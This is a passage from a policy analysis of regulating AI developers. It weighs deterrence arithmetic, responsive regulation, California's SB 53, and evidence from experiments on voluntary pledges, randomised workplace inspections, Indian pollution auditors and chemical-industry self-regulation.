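| Penalty | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
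| $500 million | $50 million | Just over 10% |
| $600 million | $60 million | Just over 8.3% |

The legal maximum matters only if the company expects the regulator to impose it. If the company expected a fine of a third of the $600 million, the expected cost would drop to $20 million and skipping the tests would be profitable again. Under the $1 million cap, the regulator would have to charge the company with more than 500 separate violations to deter it.

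With the low cap, nearly all the deterrence has to come from reputation. If customers hear about the violation only when the regulator penalises it, the reputational loss also has a 10 percent chance of occurring, so it would have to exceed $499 million to deter the violation.

Reputational losses can be large. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* describes research by Armour, Mayer and Polo on firms that British regulators disciplined between 2001 and 2011. Regulators then publicised a case only after finishing it, so the researchers could measure the market's response to a single announcement. On average, firms lost market value equal to nine times the financial penalty. But only firms that had wronged their own customers or investors suffered this loss, and share prices did not move when the victims had no dealings with the firm.

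Research on pollution has produced similar findings. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so there was little sign of a separate reputational loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and also found no significant reputational penalty in newer data.

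A dangerous AI model could harm many people who have never dealt with its developer. A developer would probably lose business if its model leaked customers' files, but it might not if the model helped a criminal attack a hospital. The law would then have to provide most of the deterrence.

Even the law may be unable to deter the largest harms with fines. A company can't pay more than it owns, and Polinsky and Shavell note that fines deter too little when the harm exceeds the offender's wealth. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the chance of a penalty were 10 percent, the fine for $1 billion of damage would have to be $10 billion for the expected fine to equal the damage, and that would bankrupt many developers. Somebody would need the power to stop a release that risked this much harm before it happened.

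### Why persuasion needs a threat behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite thought the deterrence model, which treats a company as a single person who wants money, was wrong about most companies most of the time. Braithwaite had interviewed and observed managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Many cared about obeying the law, or about a good reputation for its own sake, and the same manager could act on different motives in different situations. A regulator that punishes first will antagonise managers who meant to comply, but if it never punishes, managers who didn't mean to comply will take advantage of it.

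In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, responsive regulation, the regulator begins by cooperating with the company. It punishes the company for cheating and returns to cooperation when the company complies again, a strategy game theorists call tit for tat. To use it, a regulator needs a series of increasingly severe responses. Ayres and Braithwaite's example runs from persuasion through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and a suspended licence to the permanent loss of the licence. They draw the series as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom.

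Warning letters and fines depend on the harsher sanctions behind them. A company that receives a warning letter will consider what happens if it ignores the letter and, if that leads to a fine, what happens if it pays and carries on. The final sanction therefore has to be one that the company can't treat as a business expense. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Langbein and Kerwin's finding that companies may do better by holding out and negotiating, even over a rule that would otherwise be worth obeying. Penalties that grow with delay remove this advantage.

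A severe final sanction doesn't work well alone either. If an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever do so, because the public would find that excessive for most offences. The station can therefore ignore the agency's milder requests. An AI regulator that could only ban models would have the same problem with a developer that filed an incident report late.

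Grabosky and Braithwaite classified 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, which included the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, had enormous powers but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". The pattern fits their theory, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. An agency may also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it.

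American paper mills provide better evidence about credible threats. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tracked water pollution from 217 mills between 1988 and 1996, and estimated that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was willing to fine. Formal orders and notices without fines had no detectable effect. This supports the need for a real penalty, but it doesn't show that warnings work when backed by fines.

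Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. So a regulator may get more from a threat that companies know about than from one it keeps repeating.

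Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation, a middle course between self-regulation and detailed government rules. Each company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. SB 53 resembles this scheme, except that the state does not approve the rules. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose about managing catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore comply by writing a lax framework and following it.

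### What the defence needs

The 10 percent in the invented example is the product of several chances. Suppose that half of all violations come to light, that the rule is clear enough to establish a breach in half of those cases, and that the regulator pursues 40 percent of the established breaches. Then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

If a clearer rule settled every case, the chance of a penalty would double to 20 percent, and the penalty needed to deter the company would fall from $500 million to $250 million. If the company could hide nearly all its violations, no realistic fine would deter it. The case for imperfect oversight therefore depends on the combination of clear rules, detection and penalties.

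| Condition | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Violations come to light | The overseer knows only what the company discloses |
| Independence | The overseer acts on what it finds | It excuses a company on which it depends |
| A clear standard | Others can establish a breach | The parties argue over wording |
| A penalty that matters | Violations cost more than they gain | The company treats the fine as a fee |
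| Authority to stop | Someone can prevent harm that no fine would deter | The overseer can act only afterwards |
| Publicity | Customers, courts and other officials can respond | The company and its overseer settle matters privately |

Passing a law doesn't always create these conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies had to report.

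Independent oversight is hard to secure when few people understand the technology. Since working on the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, another of the report's writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that companies and regulators recruit from the same small group, though they don't show that the report is biased. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will corrupt regulation unless third parties take part in it. The Midas Project acted as such a third party in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which it could do because OpenAI had to publish its framework.

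Publicity can also prompt officials other than the main regulator to act. After the July break-in became public, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Oversight can bring some benefits without meeting all six conditions. Published test results can help a later legislature even if nobody can fine the company today. Safety staff need a threat that managers believe, which could come from a regulator, a court or a large customer. But anyone who claims that a weak rule will stop a profitable violation has to explain where the rest of the deterrence comes from.

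### When the first step is the last

Critics reply that a first law can block stronger ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, opposes making California's SB 53 the national standard. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the group objects that even if a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, the law "contains no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". If Congress copied the law and barred states from adding to it, no state could require more.

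The bills of December 2026 are some evidence against this fear. Besides AB 1, Mowshowitz describes SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that developers devote to AI research and could let the government cap advances in capability. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. A year after SB 53 became law, at least some legislators were asking for much more. They may not get it, and a company can support a modest revision in the hope of avoiding a stricter one.

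Critics can also argue from the evidence dilemma that a law that gathers evidence for a later one helps only if the later law arrives before the harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves warn that AI may automate AI research and improve very rapidly. The more likely this is, the less time legislators can count on to legislate in stages. Defenders can answer that passing a strict law quickly also takes political support, and that without evidence legislators may restrict the wrong things.

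### Where the two cases part

Defenders expect early oversight to reveal problems and so build public support for stronger rules, while critics expect it to reassure people and reduce that support. Researchers can test this by telling some people about a company's oversight, telling others nothing about it, and comparing how much regulation each group wants.

When nobody can enforce a company's promise, the deterrence model predicts that the company will keep it only until doing so costs more than the damage to its reputation from breaking it. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect some managers to keep it even then, out of a sense of responsibility.

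Binding law may change behaviour where promises fail, but its effect could be small if the expected penalty is trivial. Good evidence of an effect would be a company changing a product only where a law applied, or changing it after being penalised. The second kind of evidence would be stronger if competitors that had not been penalised made the same change.

The case for imperfect oversight is hardest to make when the state is the one being overseen. A fine on a government department mostly moves public money from one account to another, and the officials who made the decision don't pay it. A government can also rewrite the rule or decline to enforce it. Constraint then has to come from elsewhere, such as a court that can annul a decision, a legislature that can withhold money, or voters. Responsive regulation offers less help here, because in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid the state imposes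 the penalties.

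## Whether promises of oversight reassure the public

Critics expect safety promises to reduce public demand for regulation. If they are wrong, an empty safety policy may still achieve nothing, but it isn't preventing stronger rules by reassuring the public. Researchers have tested the critics' expectation mainly with environmental promises, and their results conflict.

People can trust a company more after reading about its good works without wanting less regulation.

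### Promises by a whole industry

The best evidence for the critics comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The researchers surveyed 1,708 American adults, 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society (a bird conservation group), 1,722 people who had signed a climate change petition, and 923 government officials.

Each participant considered two or three environmental issues from a list of six. On plastic packaging, for example, participants read one argument for and one against banning plastic food and drink containers, then said whether the government should ban them. The researchers next asked them to suppose that manufacturers had voluntarily started using more recycled plastic, and repeated the question about the ban.

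These voluntary programmes varied in breadth, meaning whether all or half of the companies in the industry took part, and in depth, meaning how much they required. For example, a deep programme required 70 percent recycled content and a shallow one 30 percent. On fuel efficiency, the proposed law would have required 60 miles per gallon, while companies promised 50 in a deep programme and 40 in a shallow one. The researchers called 40 shallow because existing rules already required roughly that much on average.

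Malhotra and colleagues measured support for regulation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much support changed when people heard about a programme. The ranges cover separate estimates for the first, second and third issues people considered.

| Group | Whole industry, deep | Whole industry, shallow | Half the industry, deep | Half the industry, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
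| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

In all three groups, a shallow programme had at least about half the effect of a deep one. The general public also responded more when the whole industry joined, but it did not distinguish between deep and shallow programmes. Two more experiments in 2018, each with about 2,000 people, produced the same pattern. On this evidence, an industry can weaken demand for a strict law with a fairly modest promise.

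Participants had little to compare each promise with, because on any one issue they saw only the deep version or only the shallow one. Someone who read that tuna companies would stay out of 20 percent of the waters where bluefin live never learned that 40 percent was an option. A person who reads one AI company's safety framework has much the same difficulty, and probably knows less about dangerous capabilities than about recycling.

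But the experiment doesn't show that companies fooled anyone, because participants were asked to assume that the companies took the steps they had agreed to. Someone who believes that containers will be 70 percent recycled has a decent reason to think a ban is less urgent. Critics of AI oversight worry instead about promises that companies break, or that only describe what they were already doing.

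### How many companies have to join

Malhotra and colleagues studied the effect of participation more closely with a second sample of 608 officials, who considered programmes that 50, 55, 75, 95 or 100 percent of companies had joined. Support for regulation fell by 1 to 4 points when about half the companies took part, 4 or 5 points at 75 percent, 7 to 11 at 95 percent and 12 to 16 at 100 percent. Support for a law seems to fall less when even a few companies stay out.

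In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that promises reduced support only when nearly all companies joined. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the effects were strongest when all companies joined, which fits the data better. Most participants judged a half-industry and a whole-industry programme one after the other, and the comparison probably made the half-industry one look worse. When the researchers used only each person's first issue and first scenario, a promise by half the industry cut support among Audubon supporters by 6 to 8 points.

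Few companies can train frontier AI models, so they can arrange a unanimous promise more easily than food manufacturers could. A joint pledge, such as the commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in 2023, should therefore reassure people more than one company's framework does. A developer that publicly refused to join might do more to keep up demand for regulation than several that joined reluctantly.

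The results for officials warrant some caution. Fewer than one in ten of those invited completed either survey, and at least three-quarters of respondents worked in local government. Most were officials such as council members and mayors, who will not be writing laws on frontier AI.

### Later experiments with weaker results

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested real corporate promises on more than 2,800 Americans. (ESG refers to environmental, social and governance policies.) In their first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's actual pledges on plastic waste, and then all participants judged a proposed law on bottle deposits. The pledges made people think the company was more moral and more credible. But they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law, and did not make Coca-Cola noticeably more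 persuasive when it argued for or against it.

The second study used Walmart's efforts to protect bees from neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide that Malhotra and colleagues had also asked about. To make opinions as easy to move as they could, Kim and colleagues chose an issue few people had thought about, added an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

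People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and that belief was associated with lower support for regulation, as the critics would expect. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules. That belief was associated with higher support, which outweighed the effect of the reassurance.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier whole-industry experiment and found no effect in their full sample. Support fell by less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. This directly challenges the earlier result for the general public. Many Americans may have already assumed by 2023 that large companies had such programmes, so they learned little from reading about one.

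In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) asked whether voluntary action by companies makes a law seem unnecessary or alerts people to a problem that needs one. In two studies, they found that a company's announcement can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics.

The kind of law may matter. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what the companies were already doing, such as selling cage-free eggs. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about much harsher laws, such as bans. If the difference carries over to AI, widespread safety frameworks could make it easier to pass a law that requires frameworks and harder to pass one that requires licences. The Walmart study doesn't fit this explanation neatly, though, because the regulations it covered included a full ban.

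### When someone exposes the promise

An empty promise might reassure people only until a journalist or campaigner exposes it. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about voluntary steps, either by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell more electric vehicles. The rest read about the same steps, then read a magazine-style article that accused the firms of greenwashing, or exaggerating how much they do for the environment.

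Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered belief that the firms' measures worked by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, but it barely changed what people wanted the government to do. Support for making firms report publicly on their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only about the voluntary steps, and this difference was statistically weak. Support for laws to cut plastic or conventional cars did not change significantly.

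The promises did not reassure people much in Kolcava's experiment. Describing voluntary steps had no significant effect on support for rules in either industry, so the accusation of safety washing had little lost support to restore. The result is therefore less discouraging than it looks for anyone who hopes that exposing safety washing will produce stricter laws.

A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a modest one. On a 100-point scale, the margins of error in Kolcava's estimates for plastic allow for a fall of about 6 points in support for legal limits and about 8 points in support for mandatory reporting. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the 20-point falls among Audubon supporters.

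Differences between respondents may explain part of this gap. In Switzerland, left-leaning and environmentally concerned respondents tended to want less government intervention after reading about voluntary steps, while those on the right tended to want slightly more. In the American experiments, support fell most among committed environmentalists, whose support was highest to begin with. Activists are a small part of the public, but they organise the campaigns for laws. A company that reassured only the people most worried about AI could weaken pressure for regulation without changing the results of a national poll.

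Most of these experiments measured survey answers rather than political action, but *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) also measured political donations. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, the researchers offered some people a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer did not reduce donations or intentions to vote for climate regulation, and a repeat in Britain gave similar results. The study concerned people's own good deeds, so it is only indirect evidence of how they respond to a company's.

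The evidence that a single company's promise reduces demand for regulation is poor. The evidence is better for a promise by a whole industry, and better for activists and officials than for ordinary voters, though none of these studies repeated the experiments on activists. Kim and colleagues also note that their work does little to show whether voluntary efforts make companies more convincing when they lobby regulators directly. Companies could gain legitimacy that way even if public opinion did not change.

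### Does a human reviewer make an algorithm acceptable?

Green argued that human review gives people a false sense of security about government algorithms. A British study by Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, offers a partial test of this claim. In December 2019, the researchers asked 2,143 people how the government should use AI to process permits.

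They used a conjoint experiment, which shows people two invented options side by side and asks which they prefer. Each option has several features, such as cost and accuracy, and a computer sets each one at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices, averaged over the other features. The method also forces people to make trade-offs, whereas in an ordinary survey they could say they want a system to be cheap, accurate and under human supervision.

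Everyone compared five pairs of systems for deciding work visas. Half then compared systems for parking permits where officials had little discretion, and the other half compared systems for permits where officials had a lot. The table shows, in percentage points, the change in how often people chose a system.

| Feature | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
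| 99% accuracy instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal against the decision | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision, instead of the algorithm making all of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

An effect of 18 points means that people chose the more accurate system 59 percent of the time and the less accurate one 41 percent. Human involvement had a far smaller effect, which was statistically solid only for visas. For the parking permits that gave officials wide discretion, people slightly preferred a system in which the official made just a quarter of the decision.

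People valued a right of appeal much more than human involvement in the decision. This is reasonable, since an appeal lets the applicant challenge a mistake that an official's involvement may not have prevented.

Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a bad system, such as an inaccurate or opaque one, but found little evidence that it did. This counts against the idea that adding a reviewer is enough to win acceptance for a poor algorithm. But participants could read each system's accuracy in a table, information the public rarely has. Someone who doesn't know that an algorithm is wrong one time in five may take an official's involvement as a sign that it works. Green's claim is mainly about people who lack that information, and the experiment didn't test it.

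Human involvement can also make a decision seem less reasonable. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines China's Health Code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of Covid-19 risk with officials' discretion. Participants judged a quarantine order in a case where they were confident they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the order reasonable when officials had been involved than when the algorithm had decided alone, even after the analysis accounted for their trust in local and central government.

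Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see the fully automated decision as more legitimate. Communist Party members tended to see it as less legitimate. The paper suggests that the disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while party members expected discretion to work in their favour. If so, people were judging the officials they expected to deal with. The British preference for limiting officials' role in discretionary parking permits may have a similar cause, though Horvath and colleagues did not establish the cause.

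Another difference between the two studies is that the Chinese respondents imagined receiving a decision they believed was wrong, while the British respondents chose between systems in the abstract. A promise of human review may appeal to people when a government announces a system but do little to reassure someone the government has just turned down.

### Public demand for AI rules

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Strong majorities in surveys on this subject can hide disagreement about what the rules should do, so the researchers varied whether a proposal favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether it was national or international.

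Average support for regulating AI was high in all seven countries. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but by only about a quarter as much. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People also had no clear preference between the two when the rules concerned AI at work, as opposed to policing or war.

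As of December 2025, years of safety pledges from AI companies had not convinced the public that regulation was unnecessary. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted technology companies were about as likely to support regulation as people who did not. This is some evidence against the view that companies reduce demand for rules by winning trust. But respondents were asked only whether AI "requires regulation", and those who trusted the companies may have had very mild rules in mind when they agreed.

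The experiment varied the proposed rules but not the companies' promises, so it can't show how the promises affected demand for rules. A series of polls would also have trouble showing this. Suppose that 60 percent of people want binding AI rules in one year and 70 percent want them three years later, after every large developer has published a safety framework. The frameworks didn't stop demand from growing, but AI also became more powerful in those years, and without the frameworks the figure might have reached 78 percent. Or the frameworks might have caused part of the rise by alarming people with their descriptions of the dangers.

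### How to test AI companies' promises

What these AI studies lack is a comparison between people who have heard about the developers' safety promises and similar people who have not. An experiment could provide one by giving randomly chosen groups different, accurate accounts of real or clearly hypothetical arrangements:

- a neutral text about AI companies, with no mention of safety promises;
- a promise by half the leading developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities;
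- the same promise by all of them;
- a promise by all of them to let an outside evaluator stop a release;
- the promise by all of them to run tests, followed by a report that one developer broke it.

The researchers would then ask separately whether people trust the companies, whether they think someone has the danger under control, and whether they support a disclosure law, a licensing law and a moratorium. Support for a disclosure law could rise while support for a moratorium fell, and a single question about "regulation" would miss both changes. Offering people a real petition to sign would show whether any effect extended to their actions, and repeating the questions a month later would show whether it lasted.

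Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. In the Walmart study, a difference of 3 points was about one-seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, is

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 16 × 7² = 784

Five groups would therefore need nearly 4,000 people. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many. The researchers should also recruit legislative staff and members of AI campaign groups, since the earlier experiments suggest that activists may react more strongly than other people.

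The most informative comparison would be between the promise to run tests and the promise to let an outsider stop a release. If both reduced support for a licensing law equally, people would be responding to the appearance of oversight regardless of its strength, as the critics believe. If only the outsider's veto reduced support, people would be giving up the law for a veto that might achieve some of the same results.

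A similar design could test Green's claim about human review. All participants would read about the same government algorithm. Some would also be told that an official checks its decisions, and some of those would also be told how many errors the official misses. If support for the algorithm rose among people told only about the official, but not among those also told about the missed errors, the reassurance would have depended on not knowing about those errors.

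## What inspections, audits and self-regulation did in other industries

Surveys can show whether oversight reassures people, but not whether it changes what companies do. The best evidence of its effect on companies comes from workplaces and factories, because a few regulators have chosen at random which sites to inspect or which auditor to send. When sites are chosen at random, the inspection probably caused any later difference between those inspected and those not.

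### Inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Each firm had a single site and at least ten employees, and each pair came from the same industry and the same part of the state.

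In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine explained why the lottery mattered. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to look more dangerous than others. Injuries also usually fall after an unusually bad year, so an inspection prompted by a bad year can look effective even if it had no effect.

The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs. In the late 1980s, after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled. A law that makes AI developers report accidents could similarly increase reports while accidents stay the same or fall.

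Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26 percent lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or closures. But their estimate of the effect on sales was consistent with anything from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 9 percent, so they could have missed a moderate fall in sales.

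The study was not quite a true experiment. Cal/OSHA randomly chose which workplaces to inspect, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to assemble the comparison group themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence "moderate".

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, randomly chose which workplaces to inspect from a list of those with high injury rates, which allowed a stricter test of whether inspections work. Researchers followed 13,251 of the listed workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, each inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 percent over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance of 5 in 100.

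*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported a larger effect from the same programme, a 9 percent reduction in serious injuries over five years. Part of the gap may come from the longer period. Another possible reason is that, within three years, OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been chosen, which makes inspections look less effective than they were. The 4 percent figure is still safer to rely on because the researchers committed to the analysis behind it in advance. Both figures imply that inspections did not prevent most injuries.

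In both programmes, an official with legal powers visited the site and looked at the conditions there. The studies can't show whether firms then improved because they feared a fine, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety. They also leave out improvements that firms made because an inspector might come.

The choice of sites matters too. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, and OSHA tends to favour those with bad records. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had sent inspectors where a statistical model predicted that a visit would do the most good.

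### Publicity about violations

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with large fines, usually those of $40,000 or more. The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because an employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000 but far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how publicity about one employer affected others nearby.

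Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within about three miles. A typical inspection reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Injuries also fell, so the improvement wasn't limited to paperwork.

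Johnson (2022) found that bad publicity improved compliance where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. This is probably because publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only when they have some bargaining power. The effects were also larger in places with strong local newspapers.

Johnson's result is encouraging for people who want AI companies to disclose more. Few employees of AI companies belong to unions, but skilled researchers are hard to replace and may have similar leverage. However, OSHA's press releases announced fines that followed inspections, so the result shows the value of adding publicity to enforcement. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a law requiring a company to publish its own account of its safety work.

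### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. On paper, the scheme had strict safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

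But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, and lost.

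Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and for about half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
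- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows the results for particles from boiler chimneys in the first two rows and for all the pollutants in the last.

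| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Share of auditors' readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors seem to have favoured numbers just under the limit because such numbers showed compliance without attracting attention.

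Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than in the old one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Even a conscientious auditor has trouble staying in business when clients can hire a more lenient one.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

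The board's penalties help explain this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up less than 10 percent of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent when they found pollution above ten times the limit. These threats were credible, since about a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. A plant far over the limit therefore had much more reason to fear an honest auditor than a plant slightly over it.

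The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues thought higher pay would have achieved little without the re-checks, because an auditor could pocket the money or return some of it to the client. They also warned that the gains might fade after two years if the engineers doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

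The closest equivalent for AI would be an evaluator that the developer neither chooses nor pays, with a second team repeating some of the evaluator's tests. A later section covers how AI evaluators are funded and how they get access to models.

### When more inspections change little

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, doubling the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants. The result was more discouraging. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance increased only slightly.

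The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the board's usual ones. When the board's staff chose where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year and the plants they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers used a model of the board's behaviour to estimate that inspections it targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The staff evidently knew something about where to look, though the researchers still considered the staff's information poor.

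Random inspections worked better in California than in Gujarat, perhaps partly because of penalties. An extra inspection in Gujarat was likely to reach a plant that either complied with the rules or had a violation too small for the board to punish severely. The two studies also measured different things, and fixing a dangerous machine may cost a plant less than treating its wastewater.

Similarly, an AI regulator could double the number of models it tests and change very little if the extra tests covered models nobody was worried about, or if developers knew that only an extreme result would have consequences.

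### Self-regulation without sanctions

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without an outside enforcer. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

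Responsible Care contained ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. It called for companies to reduce waste continually but did not specify by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

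People who study organisations disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected members to learn from one another, absorb new values and feel ashamed of falling behind. Others expected poor performers to join for the reputation and then do little. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested these predictions with ten years of public data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical facilities, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was.

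Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others of similar size in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies.

The chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Its trade association could have cited this as proof that Responsible Care worked, and the claim would have been hard to dispute without data on non-members.

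King and Lenox's findings do not rule out that Responsible Care did some good. The program may have put pressure on non-members too, since the industry as a whole improved faster after it began. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study measured only toxic emissions, so it could have missed improvements in worker safety or emergency planning.

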